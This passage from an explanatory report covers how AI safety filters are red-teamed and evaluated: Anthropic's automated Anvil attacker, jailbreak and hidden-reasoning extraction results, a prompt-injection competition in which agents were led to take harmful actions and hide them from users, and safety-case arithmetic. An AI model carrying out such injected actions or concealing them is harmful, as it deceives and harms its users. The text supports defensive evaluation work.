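Retraining quickly can also make a filter worse, so the developer needs a rule for deciding whether to release the update. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes one in *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, an October 2026 SecWest talk. His team's filter predicts whether a message is harmful, what its sender wants, and how the sender has disguised it. Automated attackers continually test the filter while it is in service. Verified attacks that get through become training data, along with honest messages that the filter wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if it detects at least as large a share of attacks as the previous version and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

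For example, the rule might require a filter to catch at least 95% of test attacks and block at most 0.1% of harmless messages. Suppose one candidate catches 98% and blocks 0.3%, while another catches 96% and blocks 0.08%. Only the second passes, because the first blocks too many harmless messages, even though it catches more attacks. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, the first would block 3,000 of them and the second 800.

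The reliability of such a rule depends on its test data. With 1,000 harmless test messages, a developer would expect one false alarm from a filter at the limit and three from the rejected candidate, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 100,000 messages, the expected numbers are 100 and 300. The test data also needs to include old attacks, or the developer won't notice that the filter no longer catches them.

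Bolloju also warns that machine-generated findings take work to sort through, and many are false. Without that sorting, a harmless message that a judge mistook for a successful attack would train the filter to block honest users.

Even rare false alarms can cost customers money. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Anthropic may still charge customers for legitimate requests it blocks.

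Developers can do some of this testing before a filter goes live. Anthropic gave government red teamers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model without any protection.

### Anvil: searching for weaknesses in hours

In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. It runs many independent Claude sessions that attack a guarded model in parallel. Researchers can suggest broad strategies at the start, and each session then revises its messages based on the replies. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing ability to reason and act over many steps, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西.

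Anvil searches adaptively for attacks on safeguards that researchers revise between rounds. Its attacks get stronger mainly when Anthropic gives it a more capable Claude model, so it is not self-play in the strict sense.

Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas:

| Target | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons classifiers | In over seven weeks and 430 hours of one bounty, a severe jailbreak on one of eight questions and weaker ones on three | More severe jailbreaks than the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and equal in one, within 24 to 48 hours |
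| Cybersecurity tasks | Reported success on 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried; 2 met Anthropic's definition | Success on all 24 combinations, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude's hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The 24 biological comparisons come from eight questions and three generations of classifier, so they are less varied than 24 separate questions would be. The result is still striking. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching its bug-bounty participants, with only "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027, and it met the goal in October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) cautions that success on a specific set of challenges doesn't show that AI is generally better than human security experts.

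Another of Anthropic's measurements supports that caution. Claude sorted samples of the human and automated biological attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. Both samples included 30 of these, while 18 appeared only in the human sample and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil carried out most of the shared strategies more effectively, scoring higher than people on 21 of the 30. The strategies only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those only people used. A developer that replaced its human testers with Anvil would find more severe weaknesses sooner but might miss a third of the kinds of attack in this comparison.

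The cybersecurity result depends partly on what counts as a success. In nine of the human teams' 11 reported successes, a second model with weaker safeguards or none had written or run some of the attack code. Anthropic excluded these nine because it wanted to know whether the guarded model would carry out every step itself. This is a sensible test of a safeguard, but a real attacker could use a second model too. Anvil did better than the human teams even if all 11 count.

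Anvil usually needed more messages to get past the cybersecurity safeguards, but it still succeeded. Most tasks took it 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. This delay is useful because each extra message gives monitoring another chance to detect the attack. If every message had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a review, an attack of 500 messages would trigger one 39% of the time, and an attack of 5,000 messages more than 99% of the time.

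The success of an attack depends on the search tools as well as the model. Anthropic's previous automated system could back up and retry part of a conversation, but it couldn't check the classifier's scores or explore complex strategies. It completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. Outside attackers wouldn't normally see a classifier's scores, so they would probably be slower than Anvil.

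Attackers also can't simply ask Claude to do the same job. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An attacker could use an unguarded model instead, but a weaker one would probably succeed less often, since Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a more capable Claude model.

### Did the filters improve?

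The best evidence that Anvil helps fix weaknesses as well as find them concerns the extraction of hidden reasoning. Anthropic hides some of Claude's written reasoning from users. Rival companies want this reasoning because they can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. The main harm is that someone copies the model, so the results may not apply to filters for weapons advice.

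Anthropic gave Anvil tasks in mathematics, science and programming and scored how completely the guarded model revealed its hidden reasoning. It also built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing a new version of the classifier with the library takes three hours instead of about a day and ranks the versions in the same order. Researchers could therefore revise a classifier and retest it the same day.

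智东西 gives these results for successive versions of the classifiers:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

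On the replayed attacks, misses fell almost 80-fold, but when Anvil could adapt, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. A company that published only the first figure would greatly overstate how well its safeguards work.

The figures for real traffic are closest to what the company cares about, but they are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic changed other defences over the same period and says it can't credit the whole improvement to Anvil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that a set of new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The most skilled attackers may also have moved to another model, which would lower the success rate without any change to the filter. And the company can count only the extractions it detects. Still, the three kinds of measurement improved together, as one would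 expect if the filters had become harder to beat.

### Repairing the model in hours

Developers can retrain a filter quickly, partly because a mistake affects only what the filter blocks. Retraining the chatbot itself can change anything it does, which is one reason developers usually wait until the next model to do it. Some recent experiments suggest that AI agents could shorten that wait.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searches the research literature, proposes a training method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and uses its scores on safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.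 The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

After reading about Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) tried something similar in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safeguards of a Gemma 4 model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent wrote its own training examples, trained a series of candidates, and tested each on the same 338 questions. Skye and Eam also set a limit similar to Bolloju's, under which no candidate could raise refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points, whatever its overall score.

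On 337 new questions, judgements that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for Google's original model. But refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 out of 348, or 7.2%, exceeding the limit. The chosen candidate, number 53, had stayed within that limit on the development questions. After so many attempts on the same questions, some candidates will pass partly because they happen to suit those questions. An automated repair therefore needs a final check on harmless requests that the agent has never used.

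## What can the results verify, and what can they not?

One valid success proves that a chatbot has a weakness, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it has none, because a better attacker might still get through. Anvil, for example, got past Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards in every case where human experts had reported no success. The equilibrium theorem doesn't solve this problem, because failed attacks can't show that a chatbot has reached equilibrium.

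Testing can still support four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Test that supports it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has a particular weakness | One successful attack that a person has checked | How many other weaknesses it has |
| A fix worked | Many repeats of the attack and of reworded versions | Whether a different attack reaches the same weakness |
| A new version is weaker than the last | The same attacks on both versions | How either version handles attacks outside the set |
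| One defence is stronger than another | The same attacker, budget and judge for both | Whether another attacker would rank them the same way |

A fix needs many repeat tests because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an attack can fail by luck. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition, and many did not work again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time. If an attack works half the time and the fix does nothing, five failures in a row will still happen 3% of the time. If the attack works 5% of the time, it takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

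Small regressions are also easy to miss. Suppose an update doubles the attacks' success rate from 1% to 2%. The developer needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Model rankings depend on the choice of attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to attack during the competition. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the selected attacks against every model, the attacks succeeded more often on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust in both tests. Attack rankings also depend on how the attacks are evaluated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one family of attacks ranked first under one evaluation procedure and last under another, and that two attacks swapped places when the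 number and arrangement of attempts changed.

Such reversals can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose chatbot A has a 2% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt, whatever the request. Chatbot B gives harmful help on 80% of attempts at one request in 20 and never on the others. With one attempt per request, attackers succeed on 2% of requests against A and 4% against B, so A looks safer. With 100 attempts per request, they succeed on 87% against A and 5% against B.

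### How much does a clean run prove?

Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%, but only for that attacker, mix of requests and version of the chatbot.

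This is a weak guarantee for a popular service. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To be confident that a million attempts had less than a 1% chance of producing one success, a developer would need about 300 million failures in a row, and the whole competition produced about 272,000 attempts.

The 63% figure also assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own unknown success probability. Suppose one request in 100 works 10% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed on only 1% of requests instead of 63%. A developer who tries each request once can't tell whether the chatbot is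 slightly vulnerable to every request or much more vulnerable to a few.

Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 87% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test that sent the same requests several times. The success rate was 100% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when a model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the chatbot will refuse next time, but some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that was wrongly counted.

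### Why adaptive attacks break the arithmetic

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but an adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, so its attempts are related. Many of its failures may come from one bad idea, and once it finds an approach that works, it can keep using it.

For example, suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a method that works half the time. A tester who stops after 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of finding nothing, in which case the formula would put the success rate below 0.6%. An attacker who keeps going will eventually find the method and then succeed on half of its attempts.

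*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. If 3,000 failed messages came from 30 sessions of 100 messages each, there were only 30 trials. Assuming the sessions are independent, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 9.5% of such sessions would succeed. This is a much weaker result than the 0.1% limit from counting each message as a trial, but it describes what an adaptive attacker actually does.

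*Cortex* also distinguishes between pooling all attempts and averaging the success rates of separate scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed on 1 of 2 attempts in one scenario and 1 of 98 in another. Pooling gives 2 successes in 100 attempts, or 2%, while averaging the two rates gives 25.5%. Adaptive attackers tend to widen this gap because they often stop after a success and keep trying where they have failed. Most attempts then come from the hardest scenarios, which lowers the pooled rate.

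In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Blind spots that the models share

More attempts don't help if the attacker would never generate an attack that works. This is more likely when the attacker, defender and judge derive from the same model, as they often do. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues also trained it against GPT-5.5, among other defenders. Anvil uses Claude to attack Claude. If these models learned from similar data, the attacker may miss the same kinds of harm as the judge.

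A second attacker helps most when it finds weaknesses the first one misses. Two attackers that each miss 20% of a chatbot's weaknesses will together still miss 20% if they miss the same ones, but only 4% if their misses are independent.

In Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers, 30 of the 54 groups of strategies that 智东西 describes appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and 6 only in Anvil's. These numbers can be used to estimate how many groups neither side found, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Anvil used 30 of the 48 groups that people used, or 62.5%. If Anvil's 36 groups were also 62.5% of all the available groups, the total would be 36 / 0.625 = 57.6, which leaves about four that neither side found.

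That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the two searches were unrelated. Claude learned from human writing, and researchers can suggest strategies to Anvil, so Anvil and the human testers probably overlook some of the same strategies. Claude also did the sorting, so two strategies would be counted as one if it didn't notice the difference between them.

Using an attacker from another company may not remove these shared blind spots. The selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Models from rival companies share some weaknesses, perhaps because the companies train them to follow instructions in similar ways. The companies' attackers and judges could share gaps too.

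Outside testers can also find what a developer has overlooked. Anthropic reports that British and American government testers found weaknesses in its filters, including universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, so developers shouldn't dismiss an attack just because it barely works at first.

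### What a public competition adds

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe ran for three weeks on a Gray Swan platform and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine companies in 41 scenarios, each with an AI agent doing a job for a user. The agent used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. The reported results exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

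Each participant controlled a piece of text in one outside source, such as an email, file or web page. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action and a model judged the answer. Anthropic, whose model performed best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants saw the models under random names and so couldn't easily favour one.

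Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario, with at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini.

The figures for Opus 4.5 also show how unevenly weaknesses can be spread across scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 35% did. Some of the difference may come from participants concentrating on certain scenarios.

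Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants didn't appear to be running out of attacks. This doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would rarely see the user's conversation and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their filters. But the rates are too low in one respect. An attack that did harm but left a clue in the agent's answer usually counted as a failure, even though an attacker who wants to delete files may not care whether the user finds out. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and Opus 4.5 did so in 1% to 3%.

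Human contests bring in ideas that a company's own staff and models may lack. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a new injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It planned to release new scenarios every week, which makes it harder for companies to prepare their models for the test. A contest also tests rival models on the same tasks, which a company's private self-play doesn't do.

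But the results of a contest depend on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of widely effective attacks in the earlier competition, and in four of the groups a single person had written every attack. If those people had stayed away, the models might have looked safer without being any different. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A falling attack success rate in future contests could therefore mean better defences, fewer good attackers or both.

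### From a low success rate to low harm

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm the successes cause. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic rates a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools as merely informational, however often it works.

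The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour and the attack success rate could be the same in both cases.

To decide whether to release a chatbot, a developer has to connect its test results to harm. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that this requires choosing what to measure and what result is good enough for a given level of risk. The developer can then make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two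 kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to enable the harm. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to make a control case, arguing that safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm.
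2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes.
3. The developer measures separately how much time account bans would cost an attacker, and adds it.
4. A risk model combines these times with estimates of how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

The risk model treats safeguards as a delay. Let r be the number of harmful requests a person needs answered, Q the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra days they need to get around the safeguards. Then

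P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q),

where P is the chance of causing the harm after that many days. For example, suppose 150 requests at five a day give someone a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the same person reaches that 10% chance after 90 days.

Suppose that 20 people a year try, half would persist for 30 days but only one in 20 for 90, and nobody succeeds sooner. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes a year from 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1. The developer subtracts the successes that would have happened without the chatbot, multiplies the rest by the expected damage from each, and compares the result with a limit.

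The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how long people would persist. If one in five would persist for 90 days, the same test results would give an expected number of 0.4 a year instead of 0.1. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend cautious estimates.

The argument also requires that the requests be representative, that the testers be more capable than the attackers of concern, and that the model behave in tests as it does in use. Apart from routine patches, the developer must also not train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, since the safeguards might then resist only those testers' methods. A developer that used a self-play attacker to train its chatbot would therefore need a different attacker to provide evidence for the safety case.

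Risk can rise after release, so Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. The developer has this time because the harm they consider takes weeks or months of effort. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. A prompt injection that leaks a password in one message is one such harm. The example also considers only novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little evidence about skilled groups.

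AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a more general procedure. They should state what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. It also recommends that outsiders collect some of the evidence or review it. Self-play results would be one part of the evidence, alongside human red teaming and tests on fixed datasets.

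### Is a more expensive attack enough protection?

Developers can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable if it makes attacks take much more effort. Anthropic's results support this up to a point, since its safeguards raised the number of messages Anvil needed for cybersecurity tasks by up to 28 times. In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards reduce risk only by making attacks slower.

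Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Good encryption also relies on the amount of computation needed to break it, but that amount should be more than anyone has. This is the right standard for deciding whether a defence can be broken. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot also needs to know how many people would make the effort to break it.

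Making jailbreaks hard to find protects a chatbot less when attackers can share the work. If one person sends 10,000 messages to find a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search took an average of ten messages per user. Safeguards then depend on the developer finding and fixing the jailbreak before it spreads.

A better search method can also suddenly reduce the number of requests an attack needs. Anvil found its first substantial leak of Claude's hidden reasoning with 235 times fewer requests than human experts, and 智东西 reports that the worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. Newer versions of Anthropic's classifiers made Anvil use about three times as many requests, but it would take five threefold increases in a row (3⁵ = 243) to cancel its advantage. Outside attackers, who can't see the classifiers' scores, would probably gain less. Even so, if a developer measured the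 number of requests needed with last year's attacker, that number may be far too high for this year's.

Whether the remaining cost deters anyone depends on what they stand to gain. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents a message, a 28-fold increase would raise the cost of a 300-message attack from $30 to $840. That would put off most curious users, but not a criminal who expects to steal $10,000 or a company that wants to copy a valuable model.
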